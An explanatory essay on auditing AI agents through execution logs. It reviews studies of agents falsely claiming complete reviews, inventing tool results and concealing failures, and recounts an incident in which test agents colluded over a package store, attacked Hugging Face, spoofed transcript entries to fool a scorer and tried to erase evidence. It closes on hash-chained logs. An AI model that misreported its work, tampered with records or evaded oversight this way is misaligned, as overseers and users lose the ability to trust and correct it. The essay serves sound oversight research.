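*LEDGER* starts from the agent's claim, while Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) start from the user's request in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. They split the request into small requirements and go through the transcript step by step. For each requirement, they record whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, whether the agent's own text supports it, and whether a tool output supports it. Every "yes" must cite a place in the transcript.

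Suppose an agent is required to review `client/api.py` and starts its final report as if it had. If neither a tool output nor an earlier note by the agent supports this, the requirement is labelled "Ungrounded". If the agent's own note is the only support, the label is "Self Grounded", which Vineis and colleagues count as agreement between behaviour and evidence. This makes sense for the question-answering tasks they studied, where an agent may legitimately answer from what it already knows. It is too lenient for a claim that an event happened. The agent's note that it did the review is the claim that needs checking, so an auditor should require a tool output.

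The extra structure seems to help models read transcripts correctly. The researchers compared automatic reports on 32 runs with a human annotator's reports, counting only entries that matched exactly. Their method matched 82% of entries on average, while the same model matched 6% when told to fill in the whole report in one go. That baseline may be low partly because the format is complicated and the scoring strict. But a simpler comparison also suggests that the structure helps. When the model explained the raw transcript in plain language, 46% of its explanations received the lowest human rating for faithfulness to the transcript. A model's unaided summary of a log can therefore add false statements about what the agent did.

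### Why the end state is not enough

Many benchmarks check only the result and ignore how the agent got there. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this hides too much. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or it may have found the finished fix in the project's version history, and the repaired files could be identical. Among failures, an agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same score of zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project.

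Customer-service tests show how common the problem can be. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and success depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the successes of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Between 27% and 78% of those successes contained a violation, such as breaking the company's rules or giving the customer false information. GPT-5 also judged the runs, so the exact shares depend on its interpretation of the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a later version of the benchmark.

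An agent that did nothing wrong can also fail an end-state check, because whoever specified the correct end state may have made a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues read τ-bench logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions and expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed those tasks, the average chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was predictable, since they began by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed.

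On ordinary runs, a judge can still learn a lot from the end state. Two of the judges that Sanayei and colleagues tested scored 0.92 without the transcript, close to Sauron's 0.96. But when the researchers withheld the transcript from Sauron on a set of criteria that included planted faults, its score fell by 0.15. The transcript matters most when a fault isn't visible in the final files.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that only results matter in the real world. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that worked once may not work again. They concede that automated log readers make mistakes, and recommend checking their labels against human judgments on examples not used to develop the labelling rules. They also recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. For example, if agents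 cheat mainly on tasks they fail, the cheating does little to inflate their scores.

However, their claim that "only logs reveal how and why" an agent achieved something goes further than the argument for behavioural records allows. Their logs include the model's reasoning text, where they expect intentions to surface, but storing that text in a log does not make it faithful. The tool calls can prove that an agent copied a fix from the version history, but not that it did so to save time.

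## How often do records show that agents' reports of their work are false?

A log of tool calls can prove that an agent's final report is false even if it doesn't establish the agent's motives. Researchers have compared what agents wrote with what they did in tens of thousands of runs. Mismatch rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the definition of a false report.

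### Claims to have read every file

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether agents finish a long but feasible review and accurately report how much they reviewed. Three of its five scenarios involve code: a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, and a release check of 221 files. In the other two, the agent either vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan. In every scenario, the agent must write a one-page brief and say how it scoped its review.

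The prompts don't pressure the agent to hide anything, and all the tools work. The largest set of files takes up 76% of the text that the most limited proprietary model can handle at once, so running out of room can't explain why the proprietary models left files unopened.

The researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times per scenario. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding software, as they would for a paying user, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

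An ordinary program first works out which files the agent touched. Under the generous rule described earlier, a single line that appears in no other file is enough to count a file as touched.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's report with the lists of touched and untouched files. It sorts each incomplete run into one of three groups: the report discloses the gap, omits it, or claims that the agent read files in full when at least one of them was untouched. The label does not depend on intent, so an agent that lost track of which files it had opened would get the same label as one that set out to mislead its user.

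| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

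Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not mentioning that the review was incomplete (27.5%). The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some of the false claims were far from the truth. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but its transcript contains text from only one of them. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules and added that this was "not a sample". It had touched 175, and one of the other 46 contained the only planted defect that its review missed.

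Omissions can be harder to recognise. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the model had never seen the contents of 85 of the files. Agents can also say clearly that their work is incomplete. In another proof review, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

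Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on every incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report claimed the work was complete or only failed to mention the gap, so they hardly affect the 80.4% figure. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't establish that its verdicts are correct.

These counts also put a ceiling on how far a user could trust a claim of completeness. The judge did not look at what the 366 complete runs claimed, so the most favourable assumption is that all of them truthfully claimed a complete review. Alongside the 409 false claims, the share of such claims that are true is then at most

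366 / (366 + 409) = 47%.

If only half of the complete runs made the claim, the share of true claims falls to 31%. It also falls if "I read all the files" means reading every line of them. Only 19.3% of runs, or about 220, read every line that the program could trace to a single file, so under this stricter meaning at most 220 / (220 + 409), or 35%, of the claims are true.

On the one-line rule, the ceiling is 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 69% for Grok-4.6. Grok does better mainly because it rarely claimed that its work was complete. In 54 of its 82 incomplete runs it did not mention the gap, so a user who took this to mean the work was complete would often have been wrong.

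The planted defects show that agents can miss problems when they leave files unread. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of defect checks (one check for each defect in each run), 1.8 times the rate for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because more of them came from the proof review, whose defects are hard to find, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. The mix of scenarios could also explain some of the difference between the runs that made false claims and those that touched every file, so another of the study's comparisons is stronger evidence. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to find it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

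An agent can read a file without checking it properly, though. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, it certified the proof in some runs. In those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one that had none. A log would confirm that the model had read the proof, but someone would have to compare the report with the proof to refute the claim that the model had checked every step.

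Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They used only five scenarios, which they made demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and if they overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are higher. To keep the files out of future training data, the researchers share them only with vetted groups, so few outsiders can repeat the exact experiment.

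### Reports after a tool has failed

Tools in real systems break, and the agent then has to decide what to tell the user. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated this decision. They had a model use a tool to look up a value, such as a bank account balance, but the result was never enough to answer the question. The accounts were fictional, so the model had no other source.

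An honest response says that the lookup failed. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value anyway without a warning, or if it declined but blamed a rule or limit that did not exist. With a prompt typical of a business system, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.10% of 688 questions.

The rate of dishonest responses depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. None were dishonest when the tool returned `status: error`, but 45.3% were when it returned `status: ok` with the value replaced by a "redacted" marker. A response counts as dishonest whether the model passes on the garbled characters "#Zx!!" as the balance or invents a balance of $4,182.30, though these faults differ in seriousness.

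The same status could also mislead an investigator, because a log entry marked `ok` seems to support the agent's report. The investigator would have to check the returned data to see that the tool never supplied a balance.

A short addition to the prompt cut the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. The addition required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Responses improved on 92 questions and got worse on one. Adding an instruction to check the result, without a way to declare failure, left the share at 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly lacked an approved alternative to answering. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. With the standard prompt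 from one of these, CrewAI, 24.67% of responses were dishonest.

Most of this evidence comes from one model, although several of the prompt changes affected three other models in the same direction. The human check of the labels covered only 30 responses. Every lookup in the benchmark failed, so the results do not show whether the new instruction makes a model reject good data.

Agents do not always report honestly after they receive an error message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. It defines upward deception as a final report that makes a task look successful when the run shows that it failed. Despite the word "deception", this definition refers only to the report and the run, as the overclaiming criterion does. GPT-5 judged the reports.

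| Obstacle | What the agent failed to tell the user | Average over 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file-reading tool is broken | That it could not open the file | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | That the information was missing | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | That it used the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | That the download failed | 72.0% |
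| The requested file does not exist online | That it could not obtain the file | 60.7% |

In one case, an agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, failed to find it, and reported a specific number with a plausible explanation. In 45.0% of the tasks with a nonexistent file, the agent created a file and presented it as the download. Someone who checked only the end state would find a file with the right name in the right place, so detecting the fabrication requires a log of how the file got there.

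GPT-5 scored 0% on the tasks with a nonexistent file. It often wrote a substitute as well, but consistently labelled it as synthetic, which counts as honest. But it failed to report a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

The required answer format explains some of the concealment. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one of several options, which leaves little room to mention a failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, concealment fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. Instructions to avoid guessing and report problems also reduced concealment, but the rate was still 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and 50.0% for Kimi K2.

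These agents concealed failures even though the broken tools returned error messages, while the model that Sethi and colleagues tested was honest whenever it saw an error. The two studies used different models and prompts. The tasks may matter too, because an agent that can't open a report on economics can still search the web or make an educated guess, whereas only the tool could supply the balance of a fictional account.

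### Promises and refusals

Logs can also show that an agent did not work the way it said it would. Shin, who gave the earlier example of an assistant that promises to open fifty files individually and then batches them, tested for this in experiments totalling 2,031 sessions. In the 60 sessions with the default wording, six models read none of the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read them individually in all ten of its sessions but never did.

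The 0% figure is weaker evidence of disobedience than it appears, because Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files". An agent that broke its promise still misreported its method, but the user may never have asked for the method it promised. When the wording included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90–100% of the time, but GPT-4o still scored 0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 10%.

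The availability of a shortcut also matters. In a further experiment, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. But shortcuts don't fully explain non-compliance. On a task that offered no batch tool, agents masked personal information before analysing it, as instructed, in only 4% of sessions. On a task that required them to record a reason for each decision, compliance was 97%. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not the order in which an agent does things.

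An agent can also refuse a request in its text while carrying it out with tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models requests for sensitive data, such as patient records, along with simulated tools that could retrieve it. They recorded separately whether the model refused in its final text and whether it had made a forbidden tool call. In one example, the model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it had queried the clinical database and exported a document.

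The study covers 17,420 runs in six regulated fields, some of which used harmless requests for comparison. Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before using a tool, they both refused the request and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with improper requests under that prompt. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused.

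To get these numbers, the researchers scored the text that the model wrote after all its tool calls had finished, so a model could have retrieved the records, recognised them as private and declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility, but argue that the query is itself a violation. Whether the log contradicts a report depends on the report's exact words. The log shows that "I did not access the patient records" is false, but it is consistent with "I cannot share the patient records". A user who reads the second statement may well assume that the agent never looked.

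### Detecting false reports from the text alone

The available tests suggest that people often can't recognise false reports by reading them, which makes records more important. Shin asked nine people without access to the logs to judge whether agents had followed a procedure. In all 15 sessions where the agent had followed it, most raters failed to recognise this. People who judge by wording can evidently distrust honest agents as well as believe dishonest ones. Language models that read the same text averaged 40–53% correct, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three options. The human raters were not experts, and Shin expects that experts might do better.

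Shin also offers a mathematical argument that no reader could detect the mismatch from text alone. Let *Y* be the agent's text and *B* its behaviour. The argument considers the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict,

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*],

where E[*B* | *Y*] is the behaviour one would expect on average given the text. It then assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*, from which it follows that the text carries no information about *D*. This is correct but proves little, because *D* is by construction what remains after a reader has used the text to predict behaviour. The text may still say a great deal about *B*. When Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs, its readers learned correctly that most of the proofs were unread. The practical difficulty is that they could not have told this report from a false one without the log.

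Agreement between readers does not show that their labels are correct. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had three people label 100 runs in which agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. All three agreed on 91 runs, but they were comparing the agents' answers with descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which do not include the correct temperature.

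Gurram also wrote a program that compares each answer with the data the correct tool call would return. Its verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The tools' data supported the program's verdict in 16 of those runs and the annotators' in none, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had executed no tool call but described a plausible result.

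A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring method. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a crude check for matching words and 5.6% with Gurram's program. The model had executed no tool in 94% of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event title, which was enough to pass the crude check.

Automated judges are poor at detecting a related fault called false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the end state shows that it didn't. According to Sethi and colleagues, no automated judge in Advani's 2026 study of false success scored above 0.65 for detection, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

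### False reports in ordinary use

Most of these experiments set out to provoke false reports, so they can't establish how common such reports are in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' (2026) study of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment between agents and developers. This figure is a share of those episodes, so it doesn't show what share of sessions contained a false report.

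AI developers have seen false reports in their own data. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, and Anthropic now scores its models on false claims of completion. Earlier, in April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed during testing to have taken actions it never took.

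### The causes of false reports

Even a complete and genuine log that contradicts a report does not reveal what went wrong, and there are several possibilities.

One possible explanation for false reports is that training rewards the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues point out that if a grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, a model may score lower for admitting a gap than for hiding it. Another possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that the models always did what they said, so they never learned in training to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. OverclaimBench does not test either explanation.

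OpenAI offers some support for the first, having attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that change but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. This kind of training may help with impossible tasks but not with merely tedious ones.

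An agent can also give a false report by passing on what its subagents told it. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of them that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

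The two groups contain different reviews, so part of that rise may reflect which reviews remained incomplete. Still, an agent that delegates may not know that a subagent skipped a file. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." The combined log proves such a report false, but if the main agent saw only its subagents' summaries, its mistake was to trust them. A developer would then need to make agents check delegated work, which is different from discouraging false claims about work they did themselves.

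The harness can also cause false reports. Gurram found that, across 13 models, the share of runs in which a model reported tool results without having executed any tool call ranged from 0% to 42.5%. In his harness, a model requested a tool by writing a line starting with "Action:" and ended the run with a line starting with "Final Answer:". It was supposed to wait for the tool's result before writing the second line, but nothing made it stop after the first, so it could write a final answer before any tool had run.

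Some models therefore wrote the tool call, a made-up result and the final answer in a single output. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the tool call. In one batch of runs, the proprietary models produced 469 transcripts without an executed tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output.

A language model reviewed the 469 runs and classified 272 as fabrications, under rules that excluded refusals, unfilled placeholders and statements of what the agent intended to do. In those 272 cases, a log of executed calls would show that the agent reported a result without using the tool. The agent's raw output usually shows that it had requested the call. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that the agent had never tried to use the tool, so an investigator needs both records to find the cause.

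Gurram holds the model and the harness jointly responsible. The model stated a result it had not received, but a harness that paused the model after its request would have run the tool and returned real data. The harness can also have a large effect on whether a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it could use its native tool-call format.

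## Can the record itself be incomplete or falsified, and what protects it?

Anyone who uses a log to prove a report false assumes that the log is complete and genuine. Neither assumption held for a large group of agents at OpenAI in July 2026. Some of their activity never reached their transcripts, and some of the agents learned to make the transcripts display tool calls that had not run as shown.

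### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

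Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how stuck agents began using a shared store of software packages as a message board. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how ExploitGym scored its tasks. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

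According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' original reasoning text. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

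### Gaps in the transcripts

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this can miss agents that contributed in ways nobody thought to look for.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators checked the transcripts against the message board. Some agent must have posted each message, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the tool calls that had posted them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

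OpenAI then supplied a larger set, which it had found by searching for the board's address. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call. They identified the likely writer of six more and failed to trace one. METR estimates that the final set contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact tool call could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

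Some of the gaps came from resets, which occasionally returned an agent's sandbox to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from one agent during a period erased this way. In its later reasoning text, the agent mentions finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts stop early, including one that ends two hours before a message from its agent appeared on the board.

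This method can detect missing activity only if it left a message on the board. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators' searches suggest this was a small share of their communication. An earlier message board disappeared from the live system when OpenAI rebuilt the package store on July 6. OpenAI kept the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

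Gaps in a record make it especially hard to show that an event did not happen. Some agents deliberately tried to trigger resets, because a reset could erase evidence of cheating from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but a successful one could have erased the evidence that it happened. They are still fairly confident that none succeeded, because the agents had a long history of failed attempts.

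The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only an approximate start and end for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, an investigator can list what two agents did but may not be able to tell which acted first.

The investigators therefore estimated the times. They found the points where an agent had seen the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, ten steps later, 10:20, they would place the fifth step after the first reading at 10:10. To test the method, they hid known clock readings one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.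 But clock readings tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one.

### Tool calls that did not run as shown

Many agents had worked out their flags by reverse engineering instead of using the intended vulnerability. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the tampering could not have improved any agent's score.

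Some agents found a way to interfere with the software that ran their tool calls. Their transcripts could then show a command that had not run, or an output that the command had not produced. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries falsified this way.

In one test, the displayed command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. In another, the displayed command should have created a file, but the transcript showed false output and the file did not exist. Comparing a displayed command with the end state can therefore expose a false entry if the command should have changed something. This check doesn't work for commands that only read a file, because they leave no such change.

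A log of executed calls could expose the fabricated tool results that Gurram found, but in the OpenAI incident the false results were in the log, which is a more serious problem.

Every case of falsification that the investigators found was a small, obvious test, described as "easy-to-notice" in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators also looked for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve some further goal, and found none. In the cases they saw, the reasoning text about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

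METR can't rule out subtler cases, because a good forgery would look like an ordinary entry. It considers them unlikely because going from crude tests to tampering that hides its own traces is a big jump, and the investigators would expect to have found something in between. An agent also had to take preparatory steps that appeared in its transcript, so an investigator who spots them knows from what point to distrust the entries.

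But the count of 96 is probably too low, because the language model that did the searching missed some known cases, including one involving the agent that started the message board.

False outputs could also affect the estimated times, because the clock readings came from tool outputs too. The investigators discarded readings that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end, which would catch large errors but might miss small ones. They report no case of an agent falsifying a clock reading. Because the times are uncertain, they can't be sure which agent invented the method. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose version spread, but this order could be an error in the estimates.

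The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, and the investigators found no plans to do so when they searched. The investigators suggest that training may have taught the models not to worry about scorers reading this text, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

As a result, the reasoning text helped expose the false entries. After the "SPOOFTEST" output, for example, the agent noted with excitement in its next piece of reasoning that the real output had not appeared. This is the reverse of the usual hope, that the record of an agent's actions will correct its stated reasoning. An investigator can't count on the reasoning to reveal false entries, because an agent that expected the scorer to read it might have written something else.

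### OpenAI's account of the affected logs

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. It says none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. At least one critic has concluded that the claim is false.

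Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors might read a different log from the one the investigators received, although METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like these. OpenAI may have meant only attempts to change stored entries, and the investigators saw none of those succeed either. Or OpenAI may consider a log unaffected if it correctly stores whatever it receives, even if an output was already false when the log received it.

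None of these interpretations would help establish which command ran. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, they saw false outputs, and OpenAI's statement is wrong in its ordinary sense. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

### Errors in reading the record

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages.

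METR describes several errors in the investigation. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten hits were genuine. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit.

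The analyst agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, labelled as harmless diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Neither analyst stated an obvious falsehood. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

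GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A commenter on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called this method of analysis unacceptable if models really are scheming and cooperating with one another.

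The objection is strongest for the summaries and the choice of anecdotes, which depend on the analyst's judgment, and weaker for results that a person can check directly. For example, anyone with access to the data can look up a message and the tool call that posted it. The investigators also compared their estimated times with 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Having another developer's model repeat the main searches would also reveal some of the errors, though two models can miss the same ones.

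Avoiding AI analysts altogether may not be practical. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation was not feasible in the time available without AI. Hugging Face had the same difficulty, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it ran AI analysts over a log of more than 17,000 events. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without a break to read that log.

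People can also read a record correctly but miss its importance. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its internal network. According to OpenAI, responders traced this to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

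### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to store the log where the agent cannot change it. This worked in the OpenAI incident. Agents found logs of their actions inside their own sandboxes and often edited them, but the edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because separate software produced those transcripts. The agents usually understood this. One wrote in its reasoning that the log it could edit was "Not source of truth."

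The agents interfered before the logging software stored anything, so false outputs ended up in the transcripts. Protecting stored records from tampering does not prevent this. The software that observes what ran also has to be out of the agent's reach.

Capable agents make the record difficult to protect. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained their sandbox on July 9. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent through the operating system, but these agents could have tampered with a monitor inside that virtual machine.

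Monitoring equipment further from the agent is safer from tampering but records less. A network gateway can record where data went without showing which command sent it. Such monitoring can still reveal that something is wrong, as it did in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's own investigation began on July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual requests involving account permissions. The company has since said it will add sensors to the host machines, monitor networks and permissions more consistently, and prevent compromised services from changing their own network limits.

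The message board had much weaker protection than the transcripts. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the computers that ran it, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until July 20. The investigators found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages, and they think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly. However, they had no transcripts from the days when agents had this access. An earlier copy stored elsewhere would have allowed a direct comparison.

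### Hash chains

A full copy of a log is bulky, but a hash can serve some of the same purpose. A hash function, H, turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find different data that give the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

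The first entry uses an agreed starting value, *h*₀. Suppose a log has three entries and someone later alters the second. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Record after the change | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opened `src/login.py` | H(*h*₀, record₁) = 4c1e | Same | 4c1e |
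| 2 | Ran tests: 3 failed | H(4c1e, record₂) = a97b | Ran tests: 0 failed | H(4c1e, altered record₂) = d203 |
| 3 | Sent final report | H(a97b, record₃) = 61f8 | Same | H(d203, record₃) = 0e5d |

If the forger changes only the words "3 failed", a checker who recomputes the second fingerprint gets d203. The log still contains a97b, so the change is obvious.

The forger could replace a97b with d203. The second entry would then pass, but the third would fail, because its stored fingerprint, 61f8, depends on a97b, and the checker would now get 0e5d.

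To hide the change completely, the forger must also recompute every later fingerprint. A computer can do this quickly, and the resulting chain is consistent. Only someone who kept the original final fingerprint, 61f8, out of the forger's reach can expose the forgery.

Zorz describes one such tool, halo-record, written by Brian Kuan. It adds a chained entry to a file whenever an agent calls a tool, calls a model, accesses data or receives an approval. An outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness has stored "3 entries, 61f8", the forged chain ending in 0e5d fails the check.

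Storing the number of entries with the witness helps detect deletions from the end of the log. If someone deletes the third entry, the witness's record still shows that there were three. But if the witness last received a deposit after the second entry, it holds "2 entries, a97b", and nobody can tell that a third existed. More frequent deposits shrink this gap but don't eliminate it.

The witness must also be independent of whoever runs the agent. As Zorz points out, a company that acts as its own witness can assure itself that nobody has altered the log, but it can't prove this to its customers. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, but the argument is sound.

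Halo-record runs inside the agent's software, so an agent that took control of that software could feed it false entries. To protect private data, it stores a fingerprint and a redacted summary of each value instead of the value itself. An investigator can check a suspected value against the fingerprint, but may be unable to recover a value that nobody has guessed.

### Signatures

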